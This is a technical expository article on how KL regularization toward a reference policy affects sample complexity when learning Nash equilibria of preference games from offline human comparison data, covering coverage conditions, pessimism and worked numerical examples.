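# How KL regularization toward a reference policy changes sample complexity in offline preference games

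## Preference games, reference policies and offline data

A preference game is a mathematical model of how developers train a language model on human comparisons. In each comparison, a person reads a prompt and two responses and marks the one they prefer. The solution is a model whose responses do not lose, on average, to those of any rival. In the offline version, the learner must use an existing dataset of comparisons and cannot collect more. The sample complexity is the number of comparisons the learner needs to come within a chosen error ε of the solution. Developers usually add a penalty for diverging from a fixed starting model, called the reference policy. Since 2025, several groups have proved that about 1/ε comparisons are enough for the penalized game, whereas earlier guarantees required about 1/ε².

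A policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x, so a language model is a policy. The general preference model is a function P(y ≻ y′ | x), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ as a response to x. The only condition on this function is that P(y ≻ y′ | x) + P(y′ ≻ y | x) = 1.

### Why a game and not a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established method, makes stronger assumptions. It usually assumes that each response has a hidden score R(x, y), and that y beats y′ with probability σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the Bradley–Terry model. Because scores are ordered, the model rules out cycles. If a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers B to C, a majority must prefer A to C.

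Real populations need not oblige. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, construct three people with these rankings of three responses:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Members of a group can each rank responses A, B and C consistently, yet a random member may prefer A to B with probability 2/3, B to C with probability 2/3, and C to A with probability 2/3. No reward function R can represent these preferences, because it would need R(A) > R(B) > R(C) > R(A). Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to evenly sampled comparisons gives all three responses equal scores. Under those scores, always answering A is as good as any other policy, even though it loses to always answering C two-thirds of the time.

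In the example, a policy that gives A, B and C with equal probability wins exactly half its comparisons against any opponent, so no policy beats it. Munos and colleagues make finding such a policy the general goal. Let P(π₁ ≻ π₂) be the probability that a response from π₁ beats a response from π₂, averaged over prompts. One player picks π₁ to raise this probability and the other picks π₂ to lower it. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists, and by symmetry the game's value is 1/2.

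The equilibrium is also steadier than the policy that maximizes a fitted reward. In a related example from the same paper, a slight change in the mix of people switches the reward-maximizing policy from one response to another, while the equilibrium probabilities change only in proportion.

It is harder to say how often real preferences cycle. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model and a preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 checkpoint. The preference model picked the better response on 94.8% of reasoning items, compared with 87.8% for the reward model, but there was almost no difference on ordinary chat. This is evidence that reading the two responses together helps a model compare them, but not necessarily that preferences cycle.

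### The penalized game

The objective that Munos and colleagues introduced, and that the later sample-complexity papers adopt, subtracts a penalty from each player's winnings:

J(π₁, π₂) = P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − (1/η) KL(π₁‖π_ref) + (1/η) KL(π₂‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the model as it stood before preference training. KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over prompts and over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, grows as π concentrates on responses that the reference rarely gives, and is infinite if π ever gives a response that the reference never gives. Both players are penalized for diverging from the reference. Player 1 maximizes J, so KL(π₁‖π_ref) has a minus sign, while KL(π₂‖π_ref) has a plus sign because Player 2 minimizes J. The inverse temperature η controls the strength of the penalty.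 A small η means strong regularization, and as η grows, the penalty shrinks and the game approaches the original, unregularized one.

The best response to a policy is the policy that does best against it after subtracting the KL penalty. In closed form, it is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of η times each response's win rate. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time and the reference policy gives each half the time, the equilibrium without the penalty is to always answer A. The penalty lowers the equilibrium probability of A to about 0.60 at η = 1 and about 0.98 at η = 10.

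Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. The fitted preference model may be more accurate on responses that the reference policy tends to give, and developers may want to stay near a policy they already know to be safe. The first reason would disappear with unlimited data, since it concerns protecting the learner from bad estimates, but the second should remain because staying near the reference policy is part of the goal.

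The penalty also changes the problem when a reward explains the preferences. Munos and colleagues give a Bradley–Terry example with a restricted set of policies, in which the policy with the highest average reward loses to another policy in that set with probability 50/99. They add that a strong KL penalty can act as a soft version of this restriction. Ye and colleagues note that the game would split into two separate reward problems if the payoff were the log-odds of winning, log(P/(1 − P)), instead of P.

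Without the KL penalty, a game can have many equilibria. If people are indifferent between two responses, every mixture of them is an equilibrium. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, which Munos and colleagues prove by comparing two candidates. At an equilibrium, no player gains by moving toward the other candidate, so a certain sum of slopes must be at least zero. The preference terms in this sum cancel because one player's gain is the other's loss, leaving −1/η times a sum of KL divergences between the candidates. Divergences are never negative, so they must all be zero and the candidates must be the same. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this regularized equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, an older idea from economics in which players choose better actions more often but not always.

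Swapping the players turns J into 1 − J, so both players use the same equilibrium policy π⋆ and the value is again 1/2. Two measures of error follow:

- One-sided gap of π̂: 1/2 − min over π₂ of J(π̂, π₂)
- Duality gap of (π̂₁, π̂₂): max over π₁ of J(π₁, π̂₂) − min over π₂ of J(π̂₁, π₂)

The one-sided gap is how far a policy's worst-case value falls below the equilibrium value. The duality gap adds the shortfalls of both players, so it is twice the one-sided gap when both use the same π̂. Both gaps include the KL penalty. In the two-response example at η = 1, the equilibrium policy has a gap of zero even though "always answer A" beats it in about 66% of plain comparisons, because the KL penalty on "always answer A" offsets that advantage.

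Papers also differ in their payoff scale. Ye and colleagues use probabilities in [0, 1] as payoffs, while Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, allow payoffs in [−1, 1]. Rescaling a preference probability P to 2P − 1 doubles the differences between payoffs but leaves the KL penalty unchanged. A game on [−1, 1] with inverse temperature η therefore has the same equilibrium as the game on [0, 1] with inverse temperature 2η, and its gaps are twice as large.

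### What a fixed dataset can and cannot support

The dataset holds n records, each with a prompt, two responses and one label for the preferred response. Each response comes from a behaviour policy, which may be the reference policy or another, often stronger, model. A learner uses maximum likelihood or least squares to fit an estimate P̂ to the labels from a class of candidate functions. The theorems assume that this class contains the true P.

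The error of a frequency estimated from k comparisons is of order 1/√k, so estimates are least reliable for responses that rarely appear in the data. If 100 equally good responses to one prompt are each compared four times with a standard answer of the same quality, about six will win all four comparisons, and a learner that picks the response with the highest win rate will choose one of those six. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this spurious correlation. They distinguish it from intrinsic uncertainty, which comes from a shortage of data on the optimal policy's actions and cannot be removed by any algorithm.

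Theorists describe the quality of a dataset by its coverage, often measured with a density ratio, which is the probability that one policy gives a response divided by the probability that another policy gives it. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of coverage for problems with a single decision-maker. Single-policy coverage requires the data to represent the optimal policy's responses well, while all-policy coverage requires this for every candidate policy. If the best response makes up 10% of the data, the density ratio for a policy that always gives it is 10, no matter how many rare responses there are. All-policy coverage also depends on the rarest response, and if that response appears once in a million samples, the ratio for a policy that always gives it is a million.

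For a game, covering the solution is not enough. Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, show this with two actions per player. The entries are payoffs to the row player, which the column player tries to keep low:

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 or 1 | 0.75 |

The data cover every cell except (a₂, b₁). If the missing entry is 0, the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁); if it is 1, the equilibrium is (a₂, b₂). Both of these cells are in the data, but the data can't distinguish the two games, so any algorithm will have a duality gap of at least 0.25 in one of them, however many samples it has. To identify an equilibrium, the learner also needs to know the outcomes when one player deviates from it.

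The data must therefore satisfy unilateral coverage, which means representing every pair in which one player keeps to the equilibrium and the other deviates in any way. This is much weaker than covering all pairs. With 1,000 responses and an equilibrium that uses only one of them, it involves about 2,000 pairs instead of a million. However, Cui and Du's counterexample has no KL penalty. A regularized equilibrium gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can give, so data that cover this equilibrium already include all such pairs. Some of these pairs may be rare, so the important quantity is how often they appear in the data.

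Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, object that unilateral coverage is circular, because checking whether the data cover deviations from an equilibrium requires knowing the equilibrium that the data are meant to help find. The reference policy is known in advance. Reference coverage requires the data to represent pairs of responses drawn from that policy. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, measure it by the largest value of π_ref(y|x)π_ref(y′|x) divided by the product of the frequencies of y and y′ in the data, which equals 1 when those frequencies match the reference. They call their condition "single-policy coverage", where the single policy is the reference, not the equilibrium. Chen and Zhang's condition is stronger, since it lets one player deviate from the reference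 in any way.

These distances can be very large for language models. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456.4 between two sizes of Google's Gemma model on 15,000 prompts. They also cite an RLHF run in which the average density ratio between the trained policy and its initial policy exceeded e²⁵, about 70 billion.

A density ratio ignores what the learner can infer from similar responses. The D² extrapolation factor takes this into account. For a prompt x and responses y and y′,

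D²(x, y, y′) = max over g, h of [g(x, y, y′) − h(x, y, y′)]² / E_data[(g − h)²]

where g and h are any two candidate preference functions and E_data averages over the distribution that produced the data. It is the factor by which a small average squared error on the data can grow at one particular triple. In the tabular case, where the learner estimates every entry separately, g and h can differ by δ at a single triple and agree everywhere else. The numerator is then δ², the denominator is δ² times the probability of the triple, and D² is one over that probability. Zhao and colleagues give the one-player version, 1/(prompt probability × response probability). A triple that makes up a thousandth of the data has D² = 1,000. If every candidate function satisfies P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 − P(y′ ≻ y | x), records of the pair in either order count toward the probability. When responses share features,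 data on common ones help with rare ones, and D² can be far smaller.

Each kind of coverage has a D² form. All-policy coverage bounds the largest D² anywhere, and single-policy coverage bounds its average under the optimal policy. For unilateral coverage, Zhang and colleagues bound the average under every pair of policies in which one player plays the equilibrium policy. Zhao and colleagues warn that D² and density-ratio conditions do not in general bound one another up to constant factors, so theorems that use different conditions are not directly comparable.

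### Caution, and doing without it

Pessimism is the classical way to avoid choosing a response whose estimate is high by luck. The learner replaces each estimate with a lower bound, which is loose where data are scarce and tightens as data grow, and then optimizes the lower bound. A response that won four comparisons out of four has an estimated win rate of 1, but Hoeffding's inequality gives it a lower bound of only about 0.39 at 95% confidence. A response that won 600 out of 1,000 gets about 0.56, so the pessimistic learner prefers it. For ordinary rewards without a KL penalty, *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves that choosing the action with the highest lower bound gives an error of order √(C⋆/n), where C⋆ is the single-policy density ratio, so poorly covered alternatives do not weaken the guarantee.

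With the plug-in estimator, the learner fits P̂, solves the fitted game as if P̂ were the truth, and outputs the solution. Wu and colleagues call this greedy sampling. Ye and colleagues warned in 2024 that it typically over-optimizes, because the solver shifts the policy toward responses that P̂ overrates.

Chen and Zhang describe KL regularization as an implicit form of pessimism. Both discourage the learner from choosing unfamiliar responses, but the KL penalty depends only on π_ref and η, so it does not shrink as comparisons accumulate. It also treats two responses alike if the reference gives them equal probability, even when one appears often in the dataset and the other never does. A pessimistic correction, by contrast, shrinks with more data and does not change the target.

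At the slow rate, the error after n comparisons falls as c/√n for some constant c, so reaching an error of ε takes (c/ε)² comparisons. At the fast rate, it falls as K/n, so K/ε comparisons are enough. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as much data at the slow rate and 10 times as much at the fast rate. However, K/n is smaller than c/√n only when n exceeds (K/c)², which is a million comparisons if c = 1 and K = 1,000. In the fast-rate theorems for preference games, K grows with η, so a weaker penalty increases the number of comparisons needed before the fast rate gives a smaller error.

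For ordinary rewards without a penalty, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the slow rate in general once C⋆ is 2 or more. Ye and colleagues added the penalty and kept the pessimism, but still proved only the slow rate. Wu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues kept the penalty, dropped the pessimism, and proved the fast rate. However, these fast-rate results measure error as a gap in J, the penalized game, and a policy near the reference may already have been easier to find. It is therefore unclear whether the penalty makes learning easier or sets an easier goal.

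## Pessimistic learning of the regularized equilibrium

*A Theoretical Analysis of Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), later retitled *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, gave the first guarantee for learning a regularized equilibrium from a fixed dataset. It combined the KL penalty with pessimism, but the penalty drops out during the proof and the guarantee has only the slow rate.

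### From comparisons to a cautious policy

The learner starts with a finite class 𝒫 of candidate preference models that includes the true one. The algorithm, Pessimistic Equilibrium Learning from Human Feedback, then has three steps:

1. Find the model P̂ in 𝒫 that gives the observed labels the highest likelihood.
2. Keep every model P in 𝒫 whose squared differences from P̂, summed over the n records, come to at most β²/2, where β² = 2 log(|𝒫|/δ). These models form the version space V.
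3. Choose the policy π̂ with the best worst case, where the worst case is over all opponents π₂ and all models P in V.

Here |𝒫| is the number of candidate models and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The third step in effect lets the opponent choose any preference model consistent with the data, as well as a policy. The step keeps both players' KL penalties.

The size of V matches the likely error of the fit. Ye and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared differences between P̂ and the true model sum to at most log(|𝒫|/δ), so V contains the true model. This limit does not grow with n, because a model that is wrong on many records gives the labels too low a likelihood to be selected in the first step. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 16.8. If one pair of responses to one prompt appears 10,000 times in the data, every model in V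 gives that pair a win rate within 0.041 of the fit's. If the pair appears only ten times, the condition does not restrict its win rate.

The original version of the paper used the log-odds of winning as the payoff, with values between −B and B. This multiplied β by 1/γ, where γ = e^(−B)/(2(1 + e^(−B))^(3/2)), because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 becomes a large error in log-odds. At B = 3, where no response wins more than about 95% of its comparisons, the factor is about 43. The later version uses the win probability, in [0, 1], as the payoff, which removes the factor.

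A variant of the algorithm lowers the estimates directly instead of searching V. It subtracts an uncertainty bonus βΓ from P̂, where

Γ(x, y, y′) = max over P in 𝒫 of |P(x, y, y′) − P̂(x, y, y′)| / √(λ + Σᵢ(P − P̂)²)

The sum runs over the records, and λ = log(|𝒫|/δ). Γ is large when some model can differ from the fit at this triple while matching it on the data. If the learner estimates each triple separately, the deduction with the numbers above is at most 0.058 after 10,000 comparisons. With no comparisons, it can exceed 1, the full range of the payoff.

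Ye and colleagues prefer the version space in theory because it does not require an uncertainty estimate at every point, but they consider a bonus easier to approximate in practice. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), which studies a different penalty for the same purpose, calls the version-space algorithm computationally inefficient because it optimizes over an explicit confidence set. The theorem therefore shows how much data is enough, but not how to compute the policy for a language model.

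### The guarantee and its coverage coefficient

Theorem 1 of Ye and colleagues bounds the one-sided gap of the learned policy, with payoffs in [0, 1]:

1/2 − min over π₂ of J(π̂, π₂) ≤ 4β√(C/n)

The coverage coefficient C is

C = max over π₂ and P of (E_x[P(x, π⋆, π₂) − P̂(x, π⋆, π₂)])² / E_data[(P − P̂)²]

P(x, π⋆, π₂) is the average win rate of the equilibrium policy π⋆ against π₂ on prompt x. The numerator is the square of the average error in that win rate over prompts, and the denominator is the average squared error on the data. With π⋆ fixed and π₂ free to vary, the ratio measures unilateral coverage in terms of the errors that models in 𝒫 can make.

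In the example with a million candidates, 4β is about 23. If C = 10, a gap of 0.1 requires about 540,000 comparisons, and a gap of 0.05 requires about 2.2 million.

Averaging before squaring lets errors on different prompts partly cancel. The guarantee for the bonus variant has a larger coefficient, C̃, which takes the worst model separately for each prompt. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely prompts with equally good data, and the learner estimates preferences for each prompt independently. Then C̃ is 1,000 times C, and the bound on the gap is about 32 times weaker. The D² condition that Zhang and colleagues use for their fast rate also takes the worst case point by point, so its coefficient is never smaller than C.

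Because C takes a maximum over opponents, it can be large even when the data represent π⋆ perfectly. Suppose that π⋆ equals π_ref, that both responses in each record come from π_ref, and that the learner estimates every ordered pair separately. If π_ref gives some response with probability 1/1,000, an opponent that always gives that response makes C at least 1,000.

Ye and colleagues give a refined bound that replaces the worst-covered opponent with any opponent π₂ and adds a term for how far π₂ falls short of the opponent's best reply to π⋆ in the pessimistic game. This term is zero for the best reply itself. Because the opponent also incurs a KL penalty, the best reply gives no response more than e^η times as often as π_ref does. In the example above, an opponent who always gives the rare response is usually far from a best reply, so its poor coverage need not determine the bound. Earlier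 bounds for unregularized games depended on the worst-covered pair.

### Five differences, one of which survives

Let L(π₁, π₂) be the pessimistic value, the lowest value of the game between π₁ and π₂ under any model in V. The proof needs three opponents:

- π†, the best reply to π̂ in the true game
- π̃, the best reply to π̂ under L
- π̃⋆, the best reply to π⋆ under L

The gap is J(π⋆, π⋆) − J(π̂, π†). Adding and subtracting intermediate values splits it into five differences, which Zhang and colleagues restate before giving their own proof:

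| Difference | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| J(π⋆, π⋆) − J(π⋆, π̃⋆) | ≤ 0 | π⋆ is the opponent's best reply to π⋆ in the true game |
| J(π⋆, π̃⋆) − L(π⋆, π̃⋆) | ≥ 0 | The pessimistic value is below the true value |
| L(π⋆, π̃⋆) − L(π̂, π̃) | ≤ 0 | π̂ has the best worst case under L |
| L(π̂, π̃) − L(π̂, π†) | ≤ 0 | π̃ is the opponent's best reply to π̂ under L |
| L(π̂, π†) − J(π̂, π†) | ≤ 0 | The pessimistic value is below the true value |

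Three of the differences are nonpositive because some policy is optimal in the true or the pessimistic game. The last is nonpositive because the pessimistic value is the lowest over V, which contains the true model, so it cannot exceed the true value. The second difference is positive for the same reason and is the only one left to bound. It measures how much the learner undervalues the equilibrium policy.

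Both values in that difference involve the same two policies, π⋆ and π̃⋆, so their KL penalties are identical and cancel. This leaves an average of differences between two preference models in V. Each model differs from P̂ by at most βΓ̃ on this pair of policies, where Γ̃ is the uncertainty Γ computed from win rates averaged over prompts. The two models therefore differ from each other by at most 2βΓ̃. A concentration argument gives Γ̃ ≤ √(2C/n), so the difference in values is at most 2√2·β√(C/n). This bound is smaller than the stated 4β√(C/n) and would halve the required number of comparisons.

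The remaining difference is linear in the preference model's estimation error. The summed squared error stays below a fixed limit as n grows, so the typical error falls as 1/√n, and so does the bound on the gap.

### Why a stronger penalty does not improve the bound

The inverse temperature η does not appear in Theorem 1. A stronger penalty can lower C by moving π⋆ toward π_ref, but it changes neither the rate nor the factor 4β. Pessimistic algorithms had already reached the same rate without any penalty. For single-round games, Cui and Du proved an error of order √(C⋆SAB/n), up to logarithms, where S is the number of prompts, A and B are the numbers of actions, and C⋆ is the worst density ratio over unilateral deviations. The log-size of a fine grid of candidate tables is roughly proportional to SAB, so Ye and colleagues' bound has much the same form. Chen and Zhang also list the 1/√n rate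 for earlier pessimistic methods in games with more players, whose interests are less strictly opposed.

This makes the bound very loose when the penalty is strong. A learner can ignore the data and return π_ref, which incurs no penalty and wins half its comparisons against itself. By Hoeffding's lemma, an opponent who also incurs the penalty can improve on that by at most η/8. At η = 0.4, π_ref therefore has a gap of at most 0.05 with no data, whereas Theorem 1 requires 2.2 million comparisons to guarantee the same gap at C = 10. The theorem does not reflect the benefit of the penalty here, which is that it brings the target close to a policy the learner already has.

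The loss occurs where Ye and colleagues replace nonpositive differences with zero, because these differences are often strictly negative under a KL penalty. The first difference in the table equals −(1/η) KL(π̃⋆‖π⋆), by an identity in Zhang and colleagues' paper. It therefore offsets part of the remaining error whenever pessimism changes the opponent's reply.

The analysis of the bonus variant keeps one such term. Its bound on the gap is

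4β√(C̃/n) − (1/η) KL(π⋆‖π̂)

The gap can't be negative, so KL(π⋆‖π̂) is at most 4ηβ√(C̃/n). For a given C̃, halving η strengthens the penalty and halves this limit, so a stronger penalty does guarantee that the learned policy is closer to the equilibrium policy. A stronger penalty does not give a better rate for the gap, because the KL divergence could be zero while the first term remains.

### Covering the equilibrium is not enough

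Cui and Du's pair of two-by-two games shows that the maximum over opponents in C reflects a real difficulty, at least in games without a penalty. Their theorem shows that learning to arbitrary accuracy can be impossible over a class of games in which the data do not cover at most one deterministic deviation and all the others have density ratios of at most 2A + 2B.

In *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) independently reached a similar conclusion for games whose payoffs are linear in known features. They measure the uncertainty of the data along all unilateral deviations and prove upper and lower bounds that match up to factors that depend on the number of features and rounds. Both papers use lower estimates of the payoff for the player who maximizes it and upper estimates for the player who minimizes it.

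Cui and Du's two games are not preference games, however, because their payoffs do not meet the condition that the win rates of y over y′ and of y′ over y sum to 1. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* gives a counterexample that meets this condition. There is one prompt with four responses. A, B and C tie with each other, and the two possible games differ only in how they fare against D:

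| Response | Win rate against D, game 1 | Win rate against D, game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

Always answering A is an equilibrium policy in game 1, and always answering B is one in game 2. Suppose the data contain A, B and C equally often and never contain D. Both equilibrium policies have a density ratio of only 3. But every comparison in the data is a tie in both games, so no algorithm can distinguish the games from the labels.

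Any policy the learner chooses can be beaten in at least one of the two games. Suppose it gives the four responses with probabilities a, b, c and d. In game 1, an opponent who always answers D wins with probability 1/2 + (b − c)/2, and one who always answers C wins with probability 1/2 + d/2. In game 2, an opponent who always answers D wins with probability 1/2 + (a + c)/2. The sum (b − c) + d + 2(a + c) equals 2a + b + c + d, which is at least 1. At least one of b − c, d and a + c must therefore be 1/4 or more, so in one of the games some opponent wins at least 62.5% of the time. With payoffs in [−1, 1], this implies a duality gap of at least 1/2, while the paper's theorem gives a weaker bound of 1/8.

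Pessimism cannot solve this problem. If V contains exactly these two games and there is no penalty, the policy with the best worst case answers B half the time and C and D a quarter of the time each, even though D never appears in the data. With an ordinary reward, a pessimistic learner can avoid an unknown response, but in a game the opponent may still use it, and answering D is one way to guard against that.

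A KL penalty can remove the need to learn about D. Suppose π_ref gives A, B and C equally often and never gives D. The penalty for using D is then infinite at any η, so both players are left with three responses that tie, and the regularized equilibrium is π_ref in both games. The learner can find this equilibrium without any data, and π_ref has zero gap in J. In game 2, however, always answering D beats π_ref in five-sixths of comparisons without the penalty.

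If π_ref instead gave D 1% of the time, D would stay in the game, but at η = 1 neither player's equilibrium policy could give it more than about 2.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues cite Cui and Du's result as showing that unilateral coverage is necessary, but that result concerns unregularized games and does not establish how much coverage a regularized game needs.

### The learned policy needs no coverage

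C does not involve the learned policy π̂, and this is what pessimism contributes to the theorem. In the five-part split, the value of π̂ in the true game appears only in the last difference, L(π̂, π†) − J(π̂, π†). The data may say very little about π̂ or about its strongest opponent. If so, V includes models in which π̂ does badly, and L is low. The learner chooses π̂ only if its worst case is still at least as good as that of π⋆, and its true value can't be lower than its worst case:

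J(π̂, π†) ≥ L(π̂, π†) ≥ L(π̂, π̃) ≥ L(π⋆, π̃⋆)

The data therefore need only be good enough to show that π⋆ performs well against its opponents.

The plug-in estimator uses P̂ in place of the lower bound, so the last difference becomes the error of P̂ on the pair (π̂, π†). This error can be positive, and the spurious correlation that Jin and colleagues describe makes that more likely. Bounding the error directly requires the data to cover π̂. Because π̂ depends on the labels, one can check this condition before training only by requiring coverage of every policy the learner might return.

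*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* derives the corresponding bound for one player with a reward and no penalty in the target. The error grows with √(C^π⋆ + C^π̂), where C^π measures how well the data cover a policy π, and the paper states that this is tight for methods without pessimism. Pessimism removes C^π̂, which weakens the coverage requirement, but the bound still depends on the square root of the estimation error's variance, so the slow rate remains.

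## Why regularization makes the loss quadratic in the estimation error

Ye and colleagues' bound is proportional to the estimation error, so it falls only as 1/√n. Under a KL penalty, a player who optimizes against a slightly wrong estimate loses an amount proportional to the square of the error, which falls as 1/n. This is because the penalized objective is curved at its maximum, so a small step away from the best policy lowers it very little. Without the penalty, the objective is linear and the best policy usually gives one response all the time, so a small error can make the learner choose a different response.

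### The best response is a softmax

Fix a prompt and the opponent's policy π₂, and let q(y) be the probability that y beats a response drawn from π₂. The opponent's penalty does not depend on Player 1's choice, so Player 1 maximizes

F(π) = Σ π(y) q(y) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_ref)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise F. The derivative of F with respect to π(y), which is q(y) − (1/η)[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1], must therefore be the same for every response that the reference policy can give. Solving for π(y) gives the best response, π†:

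π†(y) = π_ref(y) exp(ηq(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(ηq(y))

This best response is a softmax, which exponentiates a list of scores, called logits, and rescales the results to sum to one. The logit of y is log π_ref(y) + ηq(y). If y wins ten percentage points more often than y′, the best response multiplies the reference odds of y over y′ by e^(0.1η), which is about 1.65 at η = 5 and 2.72 at η = 10. At the regularized equilibrium, the policy is the softmax response to itself.

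### What any other policy loses

The softmax formula can be turned around to express q in terms of π†:

q(y) = (1/η)[log(π†(y)/π_ref(y)) + log Z]

Substituting this into F makes the reference policy cancel, and for any policy π

F(π) = (1/η) log Z − (1/η) KL(π‖π†)

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π†. So π† is the unique maximizer, and

F(π†) − F(π) = (1/η) KL(π‖π†)

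Zhang and colleagues prove this identity for each player of the penalized game, and it holds exactly even for policies far from π†. The loss measures distance from the best response, not from the reference policy as the penalty does.

### From an error in the logits to a loss

Suppose the learner's estimate of q is wrong by at most e at every response. The reference policy is known, so each logit is wrong by at most ηe. The KL divergence between two softmax policies is at most half the square of the largest difference between their logits.

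The proof uses the function Φ(z) = log Σ exp(z_y), whose derivatives are the softmax probabilities. The KL divergence from softmax(z) to softmax(z′) is the gap at z′ between Φ and its tangent at z. By Taylor's theorem, this gap is half the second derivative of Φ along the line from z to z′, taken at some point between them. That second derivative is the variance of the logit differences z′_y − z_y under the softmax policy at that point. If every difference is between −m and m, the variance is at most m², so the divergence is at most m²/2.

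With m = ηe, the loss is at most

(1/η) × (ηe)²/2 = ηe²/2

Only errors that vary across responses contribute to the loss. If the learner overrates every response by the same amount, the logit differences have no variance and the loss is zero.

For a single pair of responses, the squared error of a frequency estimate averages p(1 − p)/n after n comparisons. For a class of preference models, the sum of squared errors over the n records stays below a fixed limit, so their average falls as 1/n. Zhang and colleagues extend this bound from the records to the distribution that produced them. With payoffs in [−1, 1], the squared difference between two candidate functions lies between 0 and 4, so its variance is at most four times its mean. When the mean is small, the sampling noise is also small, and the extension adds only another term of order 1/n. The result bounds the average error under the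 data distribution, but the logit bound needs a small error at every response, which requires an additional assumption about coverage.

### A game with two responses

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.7, the reference policy gives each half the time, and η = 5, with payoffs in [0, 1]. If the opponent gives A with probability s, then

q(A) = 0.5s + 0.7(1 − s)
q(B) = 0.3s + 0.5(1 − s)

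The difference is 0.2 for every value of s. The odds of A over B are therefore e^(5 × 0.2) = e, and the equilibrium policy assigns A probability e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731.

Because the opponent's policy drops out, the game separates into two one-player problems:

J(π₁, π₂) = 1/2 + V(π₁) − V(π₂), where V(π) = 0.2π(A) − (1/5) KL(π‖π_ref)

Each player maximizes V, as if A had a reward of 0.2 and B had a reward of 0. The one-sided gap of a learned policy π̂ is exactly V(π⋆) − V(π̂), which equals KL(π̂‖π⋆)/5. The Taylor step is the only remaining approximation.

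An error of e in the estimated preference shifts the logit of A relative to B by 5e. The variance of that shift is 25e² × 0.731 × 0.269, so the loss is about 0.49e². An error of 0.05 costs about 0.0012, and an error of 0.025 costs about 0.0003:

| Estimated preference for A | Learned probability of A | Loss, Taylor | Loss, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.777 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 0.65 | 0.679 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 |
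| 0.725 | 0.755 | 0.00031 | 0.00030 |
| 0.675 | 0.706 | 0.00031 | 0.00032 |

The general bound ηe²/2 is 0.00625 at e = 0.05, about five times the actual loss, because it replaces the variance with its largest possible value. The error is typically 0.05 after 84 comparisons and 0.025 after 336. The average loss after n comparisons is about 0.10/n.

### The same game without the penalty

If p is the probability that people prefer A to B, each player in the unregularized game maximizes (p − 1/2)π(A). The best policy always plays A when p > 1/2 and always plays B when p < 1/2, so it jumps as p crosses 1/2. A learner whose estimate of p is on the wrong side of 1/2 loses the whole margin, |p − 1/2|.

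With n comparisons, the standard error of the estimate near one half is 1/(2√n). If n = 10,000 and p = 0.505, the standard error and the margin p − 1/2 are both 0.005, so the estimate has about a 16% chance of falling below one half, and the average loss is about 0.0008. With a million comparisons, a mistake at p = 0.505 would be very unlikely, but p = 0.5005 would again give a 16% chance of a mistake, with an average loss of about 0.00008. Mistakes are rare when the margin is much larger than the standard error, and they add little loss when it is much smaller. The worst case is therefore a margin of order 1/√n, so the worst-case loss falls only at the slow rate of 1/√n.

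With the penalty restored at η = 5, the average loss at p = 0.505 after 10,000 comparisons is about 0.000016, about fifty times smaller than without the penalty, though the two losses measure different things. The regularized equilibrium chooses A with probability 0.506, and a learner that ignores the data and returns the reference policy also has a loss of about 0.000016. The loss is small in this hard case because the regularized equilibrium hardly depends on which response people prefer.

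The rates compared here are worst-case rates. At p = 0.7, for example, an unregularized learner chooses B only if A wins no more than half of the comparisons, which has probability at most e^(−0.08n) by Hoeffding's inequality. The average loss is at most 0.00024 after 84 comparisons, below the 0.0012 of the penalized game, and negligible after 336. A learner who knows in advance that the margin is at least 0.2 can stop after 38 comparisons and have zero loss with 95% probability.

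Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* that about 1/Δ² samples, up to logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient to distinguish two distributions whose means differ by Δ. For a fixed Δ, this number doesn't depend on the accuracy the learner wants. The solution to the penalized problem, however, depends on how much better A is and not only on which response wins, so the learner must keep refining the estimate. Ji and colleagues make the same point about problems with many responses, where under a strong penalty the learner needs accurate rewards for all of them and the losses from separate mistakes add up.

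### How the fast rate emerged in one-player problems

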